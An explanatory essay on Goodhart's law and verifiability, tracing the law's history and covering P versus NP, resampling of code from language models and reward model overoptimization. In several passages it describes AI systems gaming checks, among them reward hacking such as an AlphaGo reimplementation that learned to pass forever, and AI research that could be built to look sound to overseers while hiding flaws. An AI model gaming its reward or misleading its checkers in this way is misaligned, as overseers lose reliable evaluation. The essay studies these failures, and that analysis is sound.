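# Verifiability and Goodhart's law: when a solution can be checked automatically and when it needs human judgement

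## Checks, aims and Goodhart's law

Verifiability is how easily someone can find out whether a proposed solution is right. It varies widely between kinds of work. A computer can run a program against a list of tests in seconds, while a finding in medicine or psychology may wait years before another laboratory repeats the experiment. People use the results of checks to decide pay, promotions and publication, and to train machines. A measure used in this way tends to stop measuring well. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and it means that the quality of a check limits how hard anyone can safely push for a better score on it.

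Tasks vary in how easily their solutions can be checked, from writing a program that passes a test suite to reporting an experimental finding that will hold when other researchers repeat the experiment. A test suite is a collection of small trials, each of which runs the program on an input and compares its output with the expected one.

| | A program that passes a test suite | A finding that holds when repeated |
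|---|---|---|
| Cost of one check | A little computer time | Staff, participants and materials, often on the scale of the original study |
| Delay | Seconds to hours | Months to years |
| Would two checkers agree? | Almost always, if they run the same tests on the same set-up | Often not: they may dispute whether the repeat was faithful, and how close its result has to come |
| What the check leaves out | Inputs that no test tries; whether the code is secure, readable or useful | Other populations and settings; whether the explanation of the result is right |

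Suppose a library needs software to put its members' names in alphabetical order, and gives the programmer ten lists with their correct orderings. The *aim* is what the person who sets the task wants, whether or not she has written it down. Here it is the right order for any list the library will ever have, not just these ten. A *check* is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a proposed solution, such as comparing the program's output with the ten correct orderings. Machine-learning papers call this a verifier. A *proxy* is a measure that stands in for the aim because it is easier to apply, such as how many of the ten lists the program orders correctly.

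A program that stores the ten expected outputs and prints the one that matches the input passes every test but cannot sort a new list. It is a *false pass*, a solution that the check accepts although it misses the aim. The opposite error is a *false fail*, a solution that the check rejects although it meets the aim. This would happen if two members shared a name and the test accepted only one order for their records, when either order would suit the library.

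In the experimental task, the aim is to find a real effect, such as a short nap helping people remember a list of words, and the check is to repeat the experiment with new participants. Luck can produce a false pass. If naps do nothing, about one repeat in forty will still show a significant benefit under the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and another one in forty will show significant harm. A false fail happens when naps do help but the repeat has too few participants to detect the benefit.

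Repeating a study takes so long that journals and employers seldom wait for it. They go by what they can see sooner, such as the significance of the original result or the number of citations. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, describe how impact replaces "being a good scientist" as the goal, and a citation count then replaces impact. They say people use proxies because the true goal may take too long to compute, be hard to describe or be unknown. People can also use a proxy without noticing. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount the case of a model for predicting strokes from medical records, in which accidental injuries and colonoscopies came out as warning signs. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, had the tests and received the billing code for a stroke, not who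 had had one, so the model had largely learned to recognise people who use a lot of health care.

*Gaming* is raising the score through false passes, whether or not anyone intends it. The programmer who stores ten answers does so deliberately, but someone who generates millions of programs at random and keeps the best scorer could end up with a program that does the same without meaning to cheat. When a learning algorithm games its score, researchers call it reward hacking. Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which learned to pass forever if the rules allowed it to pass. *Selection pressure* is how strongly people or training procedures favour solutions for their score on the check. A manager who pays for each passed test applies much more of it than one who only glances at the results.

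### Where the law comes from

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many adopted a target for the money supply instead. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's copy of his encyclopedia entry, Goodhart recalls that each country chose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) whose past relation to incomes, and hence to inflation, looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. He allows that the oil shock and a property boom and bust would have done some damage anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the aggregates the banks had targeted.

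At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart remarked that any regularity seen in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The bank credits his paper "Problems of Monetary Management" with the first reference to the law. He intended the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Radix UK's *Big data* reports him saying decades later that he was better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of academic articles.

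At about the same time, the economist Robert Lucas argued more formally that people change their behaviour when policy changes, which undoes the relationships the policy relied on. Goodhart thinks his own remark contains the core of that critique and goes a little wider, because the authorities who set a target also like to show that they have met it. A check can therefore also fail because of the checkers, who may adjust their own conduct or look away while the people they regulate manipulate the figures.

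The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. She was building on Keith Hoskin, who had used nearly the same words a year earlier. In her example, the more an upper second-class degree is expected of every student, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Goodhart had spoken of a relation between economic statistics, but Strathern's sentence applies to any measure with a target attached, which is why people now quote it about schools, hospitals and software.

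Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell's law is arguably older than Goodhart's. The American psychologist Donald Campbell held that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt" the activities it was supposed to track. Campbell's law thus adds to Goodhart's the claim that the measured activity gets worse along with the measure.

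An American teaching experiment in Texarkana, around 1970, suffered both kinds of damage. Private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, so the scores no longer showed what the children knew, and the children had spent their lessons learning those answers. The contractors argued that the agreed goal had been better scores on that test, which amounts to saying that there was no aim apart from the check.

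In the 2000s, emergency departments in England faced waiting-time targets. Thomas and Uminsky, drawing on a study by Bevan and Hood, report that some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff into the emergency room, and some kept patients queuing in ambulances. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been. Patients may misremember their waits, so manipulation may not explain the whole gap, but the cancelled operations are the kind of harm Campbell described, whatever the true figure was.

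Campbell also compared the vote count with the census in Chicago. People trusted the census more, even though it had few precautions and the vote had elaborate ones. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on votes, while until recently little had depended on the census. He conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but the comparison suggests that judging a check requires considering what people stand to gain by passing it as well as its safeguards.

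### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures by mechanism. In their model, someone who cannot observe their goal directly accepts every option whose proxy score reaches some threshold, as with a pass mark.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest variant, and it is unavoidable when a measure is inexact. A laboratory tries forty ways of improving memory and reports the one with the largest effect. Every measured effect is a true effect plus some luck, and luck probably inflated the largest one, so it will tend to shrink when someone repeats the study. Chance may also have played a part in Goodhart's own case, since the most stable of several historical records is likely to owe something to luck. But luck alone would only bring the chosen aggregates back to the level of the others, and Goodhart saw them do worse than the others, so there must have been another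 cause.

In the *extremal* variant, selection leads to cases where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among the sorting programs that come with modern programming languages, those that are quick on twenty names are mostly quick on a million, so a team might reasonably save effort by timing its candidates on short lists. If the team then searches hard for the fastest program on short lists, it may well end up with insertion sort, a simple method whose running time typically grows with the square of the list's length. On a million names, it is thousands of times slower than a good method. The team's rule of thumb was sound for the programs it had seen. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of failure, in which the rule was too simple, from a change of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

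Selection alone can produce both of those, but *causal* Goodhart requires someone to intervene. Careful programmers tend to write reliable code and also to leave plenty of comments, which are notes for human readers. If a manager notices the correlation and orders more comments, the programmers will write more of them, but the code will be no more reliable, because the programmers' care produced both and the order has not made anyone more careful.

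*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example involving reward models, which predict human ratings and provide a score for training. Informative answers are often long. If a reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores for their length, selecting by score produces longer answers that are no better. However, the two papers classify the variants differently. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify pure selection on a misleading feature as regressional or extremal, whereas the 2022 paper describes causal Goodhart as a generalisation of the regressional kind and predicts that the two will look much alike in its experiments.

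The *adversarial* variant involves a second party with its own goals. For example, a contractor whose fee depends on passing tests might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect when the incentive itself causes the problem, after the possibly untrue story that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) excluded this variant on the ground that the models it studied were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies, and warned that its results might no longer hold once models were.

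The variants often occur together, but they call for different repairs. A larger sample reduces the luck in the memory study but does nothing about a contractor who has seen the tests. The variants also differ in how much harm they do, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation of the measure is useless, from a strong one, under which it damages the goal.

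### Cheapness and coverage

"Easy to check" combines two properties: how little time, money and skill the check takes each time, and how much of the aim it tests. The comparison of the sorting program with the nap study suggests that the easier a solution is to check, the less room there is for gaming and the less need for judgement, but this claim doesn't separate the two properties. Sometimes they go together. Multiplying two proposed factors of a number to see whether they give that number takes a moment and tests the whole aim.

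Essay-grading software takes little human time, but it measures only a small part of an essay's quality. Thomas and Uminsky found in 2020 that it was used in at least 22 American states. It mainly scores features such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and subject-verb agreement, and it gives high marks to gibberish that a computer has generated at random from sophisticated words. Students from mainland China also got higher marks from the software than from expert graders, possibly because they had memorised passages in advance. The university audits Strathern described, by contrast, took up a lot of skilled people's time, yet according to *‘Improving ratings’* they examined how institutions provided for students' education more than the education itself.

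Being easy to run does not by itself make a check hard to game, and may make it easier to game, because people can run it a million times and every run is another chance to stumble on a false pass. If any checks are hard to game, they are the ones with high coverage, but a person has to judge separately how much of good writing the software covers. In Texarkana, the test was quick to mark and any two markers could have agreed on the scores, but it took an outside evaluator to discover what the contractors had been teaching.

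## When checking a solution is easier than finding one

A Sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already in place. The solver fills the remaining cells so that every row, column and each of the nine three-by-three boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. A hard puzzle can take an evening, because a digit that looks right may lead to a contradiction twenty cells later. Checking a finished grid takes a few minutes and no ingenuity, since there are only 27 rows, columns and boxes to look through. The check also tests everything the solver is trying to achieve, because any grid that keeps the given digits and obeys the rules is a solution.

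Some problems have a far wider gap between finding a solution and checking one. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. RSA, an encryption method used across the internet, relies on this difference.

### What NP means

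Computer scientists measure difficulty by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. Newspaper Sudoku has only one size, so they imagine larger versions, in which each box is *n* cells wide and the whole grid is *n*² cells wide. Such a grid has 3*n*² rows, columns and boxes of *n*² cells each, so the checker reads 3*n*⁴ entries. That is 243 for the newspaper puzzle and 30,000 for a grid a hundred cells wide. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every possible filling takes far longer. A newspaper puzzle with 30 given digits has 51 empty cells and 9⁵¹ ways to fill them, a 49-digit number. Good solvers avoid nearly all of that work, but no known method solves every grid in polynomial time.

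NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can confirm any "yes" answer in polynomial time if it is given a suitable solution to check. "Does this grid have a solution?" is in NP because a correctly filled grid shows that the answer is yes. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without that help. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve the problem in polynomial time can ignore the proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. This conjecture, written P ≠ NP, is the precise form of the claim that some solutions are easier to check than to find.

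If the conjecture is true, Sudoku on grids of every size is one of those problems, because a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Factoring might not be, because a fast way to factor large numbers could exist even if P ≠ NP, so people trust RSA largely because many have tried to find one and failed.

The definition of NP requires short, easily checked proofs only when the answer is "yes". A correctly filled grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a puzzle has none, and someone checking that claim might have to repeat the whole search. Similarly, a single input can prove that a program has a bug by crashing it, but can't prove that the program is free of bugs.

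### Tasks that are as hard to check as to do, or harder

For many tasks, checking a solution takes about as much work as finding one. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers. The obvious way to check the total is to add the numbers again, which takes as long as it did the first time. Casting out nines, an old shortcut that compares remainders on division by nine, takes less effort but misses some errors, including any swap of two digits in the total. Wei also mentions some data-processing programs, where understanding someone else's code well enough to be sure it is correct takes as long as writing one's own.

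For other tasks, proposing a solution is easier than checking it. Anyone can recommend eating only bison and broccoli, but Wei thinks it would take years to find out whether the diet benefits a general population. Checking every statement in an essay may also take longer than writing the essay. The essay's author can make it faster to check by giving a source for each claim, so that the checker only has to look it up, but nothing the diet's inventor could write would replace years of observing people on the diet.

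"Easy to check" can mean easier than solving the problem or easy in itself. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) uses the first sense, so a proof that took ten years to find and takes a year to referee would count as easy to check. The paper excludes tasks that people evaluate by social norms or personal feeling, to keep the question tractable.

One of Wei's examples is doubtful. He says that a team of engineers needs many years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly verify that the site works properly. A layperson can post a photograph and see it appear, but this check is quick partly because it covers so little of the work. She can't see whether the site stores passwords safely or what will happen when ten million people log on at once, and the engineers spent a good part of those years on such problems.

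### Programs that halt

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues that people are wrong to conclude from the conjecture P ≠ NP that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture supports only the claim that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". He finds this narrower claim rather less impressive, and offers a counterexample to the general one.

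A program halts if it eventually stops running. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello", but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a second program, D, which takes a program's text as input and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs that the program halts, and stops if H outputs that it doesn't. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. H is wrong about D in either case, so no such H can exist.

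If a program halts, running it for long enough will show this. But simply running it can't show that it will never halt, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. Working out whether even a short program halts can be as hard as settling an open question in mathematics. For example, a program that tests a conjecture on each whole number in turn, and stops at the first exception, halts only if the conjecture is false.

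One commenter on the post complained that Wentworth had changed the task, because usually someone else sets the problem and the solver has to find an answer, whereas here the proposer picks the program and will naturally pick an easy one. Another offered an example they thought was better. It is easy to multiply two primes to produce a semiprime, but a person who receives only the product would have to factor it to be sure it is one. If the maker also hands over the two primes, the check is quick, so how hard the number is to verify depends on what comes with it. A third commenter thought the halting example had this same problem, because the program's author had given no support for the claim that it halts. A checker can ask for a proof, and send back any proof that is too hard to follow.

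The checker can also reject unclear cases. One reply compared the problem to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Someone who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments and a definition of "tall", or she could ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can accept only programs without loops or recursive calls (where a program calls itself) and send back the rest. Her check never passes a program that runs forever, but it rejects many programs that do halt, since most useful programs contain loops. This approach works well when the proposer can easily supply a clear case, as with the sand, and badly when all the useful solutions are unclear. Another commenter pointed out that most websites use it. It is hard to tell whether HTML, the code of web pages, is harmless, so they have their users write in a simpler notation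 that can do little damage.

Mathematical results on program analysis also suggest that checking can be easier than finding despite Turing's theorem. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare finding true statements about a program's behaviour, such as "this number is never negative", with checking statements already proposed. They prove a version of Rice's theorem for both tasks, but also show that finding the statements is harder in a precise sense. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result from halting to other properties of what programs do.

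Wentworth's side of the thread answered the sand pile example. A checker has to be right about every input she might receive, because a proposer with a reason to exploit her will look for the ones she gets wrong. Asking for another attempt whenever a program looks borderline doesn't protect her, because the program that fools her won't look borderline. The rule against loops still works against such a proposer, since no program without loops or recursion can run forever, but a person's confidence after reading a program doesn't guarantee that it stops.

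### Is research easier to judge than to do?

The argument matters to people who hope to hand research over to AI systems. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to alignment researchers, Jan Leike (2023) described "evaluation is easier than generation" as a very general principle. For example, spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose between phones they could never build. He admitted exceptions in cryptography. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing one's name is much easier than telling whether a signature is real. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of a secret key can make one.

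Leike claimed that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. If so, people could judge research that they had trained AI systems to do. He acknowledged the main objection, which is that such a system would have an incentive to produce proposals that look good to people but contain flaws they would struggle to find. He replied that it would be very strange if judging an idea were as hard as having it, because a researcher with a good idea could not convince her colleagues until they had all thought of it independently.

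Leike's reply is a strong argument that researchers can recognise good work, which addresses the worry about false fails. The objection was about false passes, and the reply is much weaker evidence that researchers can recognise bad work designed to persuade them, because ideas would spread just as well among colleagues who were too easily convinced.

Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this question. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, his best guess is that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy in some sense, not just easier than generating them. Wentworth writes that if this were true, delegation would be workable in a deep and general way. He warns that he is using his own terms rather than Christiano's, so Christiano might not accept the guess.

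The replies to the halting post make the best case for the optimistic view, drawing more on everyday experience than on complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. The sceptical answer is that these examples depend on nobody expecting the checker to catch everything. If missing an error in a paper carried a death sentence, almost no one would feel competent to review. The optimist replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching what is wrong.

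Both sides agreed that it is harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software. The attacker can hide a flaw in one place, while the defender has to search everywhere. The optimist argued that a flaw is easy to confirm once found, and that another AI system could find it. Leike similarly says he would find it much easier to check a bug that a model had pointed out than to find it unaided. Debate between AI systems, and the interactive proofs that partly inspired it, develop this idea. But as with Sudoku, only one of the two answers is easy to check. A reported flaw comes with something to check, such as the input that triggers it. If the assistant reports no flaws, the person has only its word for that, and one commenter objected that fixing one reported problem after another never shows when the program is finally right.

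People may still be unable to recognise some flaws even after someone has pointed them out. The optimist asked for an example in software. The sceptic replied that a lack of known examples was very weak evidence against such flaws, because people would mostly fail to notice them, however common they were. The sceptic suggested looking at entries to a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, and also cited juries, who hear each lawyer point out the holes in the other's case and still often decide wrongly. Another commenter doubted the jury example, since jurors may misunderstand or ignore their instructions.

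The optimist answered that one could look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and see how the difficulty grows. The optimist had looked at some results of the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and judged that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. In software, a person who claims to have found a security hole can also settle the matter by attacking the system through it. That seems right, but it is much less clear what would count as such an attack on an argument about how a future AI system will behave.

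Leike proposed an experiment for cases where the right answer is unknown. Researchers add a subtle flaw to a real answer, and evaluators judge either the original or the altered version, with or without help from an AI system. In an earlier study of this kind, people who also read critiques written by a language model found more flaws in summaries, though Leike called the effect fairly subtle. He conceded that flaws people insert may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones. The method also counts only known flaws, so research papers written by AI systems may be a harder test of his claim.

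### Verifier's law

Wei therefore predicts, in what he calls the "verifier's law", that training AI to do a task gets easier in proportion to how well people can verify the solutions, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He divides verifiability into five properties. The library's sorting program, which a computer checks against ten lists with known orderings, has four of them.

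| Property | What it requires | The library's ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what good solutions are | Yes: the names are in alphabetical order or they aren't |
| Fast to verify | Checking a solution takes a few seconds | Yes |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes |
| Low noise | The result follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible | No: a program that has stored the ten answers gets full marks |
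| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | Roughly: programs can score anything from 0 to 10 |

Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns through many small adjustments, and a fast, informative check allows many of them and gives each a lot of guidance. Factoring shows why the fifth property matters. Checking a proposed pair of 1,000-digit primes easily meets the first four, but a wrong pair gives almost no information about where the right one lies, so a learner can't improve its guesses gradually. Factoring is not a counterexample to the law only because the law is limited to tasks that are possible to solve.

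As evidence, Wei notes that most proposed AI benchmarks (standard sets of problems for comparing systems) are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved them. He adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because if researchers have mostly worked on problems they could check, we can't tell from their success how they would have done on the others.

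His other example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. Only that one problem needs solving, so the solution can be useless for any other, which would normally be a failure in machine learning.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. In competition mathematics, according to *Rethinking Verifiability*, checking a final answer without the official answers is almost as hard as solving the problem, because a bare number shows so little of the reasoning behind it. With the answer key, a computer only has to compare two expressions. Test cases also make programming exercises easier to check, if they cover enough of the situations the program might meet. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the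 task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of the famous ones speeds up the check, but a name that isn't on it may still be right.

Someone has to prepare the check by working out the answers or deciding what result each test should expect. Software engineers call the second task the test oracle problem. This preparation is worthwhile if the check runs thousands of times, as it does in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check scores a model's attempts during training. *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes RLVR, where the model practises on problems that have an answer key and must then solve new ones without it, from AlphaEvolve's situation, where anyone can check a packing of hexagons even if nobody has solved the problem before. A key can also let bad work through, because a student who makes two errors that cancel out gets the same mark as one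 who makes none.

Of Wei's five properties, only low noise concerns Goodhart's law, because it is the only one about how well the check follows the aim. Everyone at the library agrees on alphabetical order, for example, but a program can still pass the check with ten stored answers. A faulty check can be easier to game when it is fast and can run on many solutions at once. A continuous reward probably makes gaming easier too, because it guides training towards whatever scores slightly better.

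"Noise" also understates the problem, because it suggests random error. Random error shrinks if someone repeats the check and averages the results, but the program with the stored answers passes every time. Averaging would not help with the extremal variant of Goodhart's law either, where a long search turns up odd cases that the check gets badly wrong. This hardly matters for the hexagons, because a smaller hexagon that really holds the eleven is what the mathematicians wanted. But training an AI system on laypeople's verdicts about websites would favour sites that look right to laypeople, whether or not the passwords were safe.

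## How selection turns a check's errors into gaming

A check that accepts every correct solution and only 5% of wrong ones can still accept more wrong solutions than correct ones. This can happen when a solver submits many wrong solutions for every correct one.

Let *p* be the solver's success rate, which is the share of attempts that are correct, and let *f* be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong attempts that the check accepts. If there are no false fails, a share *p* of all attempts are correct and pass, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass. So

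*P*(correct | pass) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose *f* is 5% and the solver gets a task right 10% of the time. A hundred attempts produce on average 10 correct passes and 4.5 false ones, so 69% of accepted solutions are correct. On a harder task with a success rate of 1%, there are about five false passes for each correct one, and only 17% of accepted solutions are correct. Raising that share to 90% would require a false-pass rate of about 0.1%.

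More attempts change which tasks end up with an accepted solution, but not these percentages, because every attempt at a task is equally likely to be right. The table shows the average results for 2,000 tasks of each kind if the solver stops working on a task as soon as an attempt passes.

| | One attempt per task | Up to four attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 220 | 715 | 1,715 |
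| Wrong solutions accepted | 189 | 651 | 2,285 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are correct | 54% | 52% | 43% |
| Correct minus wrong | +31 | +64 | −570 |

After one attempt, most accepted solutions are for the easier tasks. With unlimited attempts, every task gets an accepted solution, but five in six of those for the harder tasks are wrong.

If a false pass does as much harm as a correct solution does good, making unlimited attempts does more harm than good, even if the attempts use no resources. An attempt is worth making only if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, which here means a success rate above about 4.8%. A solver who could tell the easier tasks from the harder ones would keep trying the easier ones and skip the rest. Without that ability, the solver should stop after four attempts, because by then too many of the remaining tasks are hard.

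False fails matter less if a check has no false passes, since the solver can try again. If it does have false passes, false fails lower the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If the check in the example also rejected half of the correct solutions, that share would fall from 69% to 53% for the easier task.

### Trying until something passes

Language models made repeated attempts practical on a large scale. A developer can have a cheap model write hundreds of programs and keep the first one that passes the tests, and some researchers hoped this would let weak models match strong ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested the idea in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. As the check, they used the tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises with a few tests each. To find out which programs were correct, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which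 have many more tests for the same exercises. They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

The weaker a model was, the more of its passing programs failed the larger set of tests. Even with unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy rises only to the share of its passing programs that are correct. For many of the weaker models, that share was lower than the share of exercises that GPT-4o, the strongest model in the experiment, solved at the first attempt, so they could not match GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

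The formula predicts that weak models will have a larger share of false passes even if the tests catch every model's mistakes equally often, because a lower *p* reduces the share of passes that are correct. Weak models may also produce more false passes because, as Stroebl and colleagues suspect, they understand the exercises less well.

Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, resemble the example with two kinds of task. The easier exercises made up 58% of the set, and the model succeeded in 87% of its attempts at them and 13% of its attempts at the rest. The tests accepted a quarter of its wrong programs. On these figures, 84% of the programs that pass at the first attempt are correct, but this falls to 72% with unlimited attempts.

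The researchers also gave each correct program a value of 1, set a penalty for each false pass, and ignored computing time. When the penalty was 4, none of the four Llama and Code Llama models they compared did best with more than five attempts. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. False passes built up much more slowly for some models than for others, so more attempts were worthwhile for those models when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain the difference.

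Most of the false passes examined were ordinary mistakes. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. The false passes were also less likely to follow instructions about naming and comments, which no test checked.

### Scores with heavy-tailed errors

Many checks give a score rather than a pass or fail, and people then choose whatever scores highest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model the score as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *M* is an option's measured score, *G* is how well it serves the goal, and *ξ* is the discrepancy between the two. In most of their cases, the discrepancy is independent of *G*, so the score overrates good and bad options equally often.

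The effect of stricter selection then depends on how common very large discrepancies are. Their distribution may have a light tail, like human height, where nobody is three times as tall as the average adult, or a heavy tail, like wealth, where a few people have many thousands of times the average.

If the goal and the discrepancy both follow a normal distribution, which has a light tail, choosing higher scores keeps improving the goal. Among the top-scoring options, the correlation between score and goal shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal can only lie between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is somewhat heavier, the goal improves up to a point and then stays level, which is the weak Goodhart's law.

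With a power-law discrepancy, which has an even heavier tail, stronger selection first improves the goal and then brings it back to what a random pick would give. If the goal can't exceed 1, a score of 1,000 shows only that the discrepancy was at least 999, and with such a heavy tail this is almost as likely for a useless option as for an excellent one. Before that point, the correlation between score and goal among the top options can even become negative, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the strong Goodhart's law. This happens because a worse option needs a larger discrepancy to reach the top, and under a power law, the larger the required discrepancy, the further the actual one tends to exceed it.

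They also estimate how strictly one can select before a heavy-tailed discrepancy starts to do harm. If *ρ* is the correlation between score and goal across all options, the share of options kept should be at least √(1/*ρ*² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least the top 48% (they print 49%). With 0.99, it means keeping at least the top 14%, and selecting only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. By their rough condition for normal distributions, however, a score with a correlation of 0.99 would still be useful for selecting the top one in 50 billion.

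These figures depend on how the goal and the discrepancy are distributed. When the goal also followed a power law, but with a lighter tail than the discrepancy's, the harm in their example began only when they kept about one option in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the score becomes a better guide to the goal among the highest-scoring options. A validation study that reports only a correlation can't show which of these outcomes to expect, because the same correlation is compatible with all of them.

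If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, selection can waste effort but can't do worse on average than picking at random, since a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given threshold on the check. Selection can do worse than random only if the check overrates bad options in particular. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the system, measured and true user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539.

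*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and sorts outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal as selection becomes stricter.

| Outcome | What happens under ever stricter selection |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The score still tracks the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation disappears, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
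| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The new definitions are stricter about harm, so the case in which the goal falls back to its average counted as strong in the 2024 paper but counts only as weak here. With normal distributions, the outcome is benign whether or not the discrepancy is related to the goal, as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy.

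In their other example, the large discrepancies occur on poor options. The goal then falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, the reverse of what the independent cases would suggest. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that predicting the damage requires knowing which solutions the check overrates as well as how large its errors are.

### How far can one push a reward model?

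*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper from OpenAI, measured this kind of decline for reward models. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the language model itself.

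As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and later fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 6 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. With *d* as its square root, these formulas fitted the gold score *R*:

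Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *α* describes the early gain and *β* how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to a thousand answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to sixty thousand.

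Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peak gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping the training earlier. It did not improve the best gold score for a given distance, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

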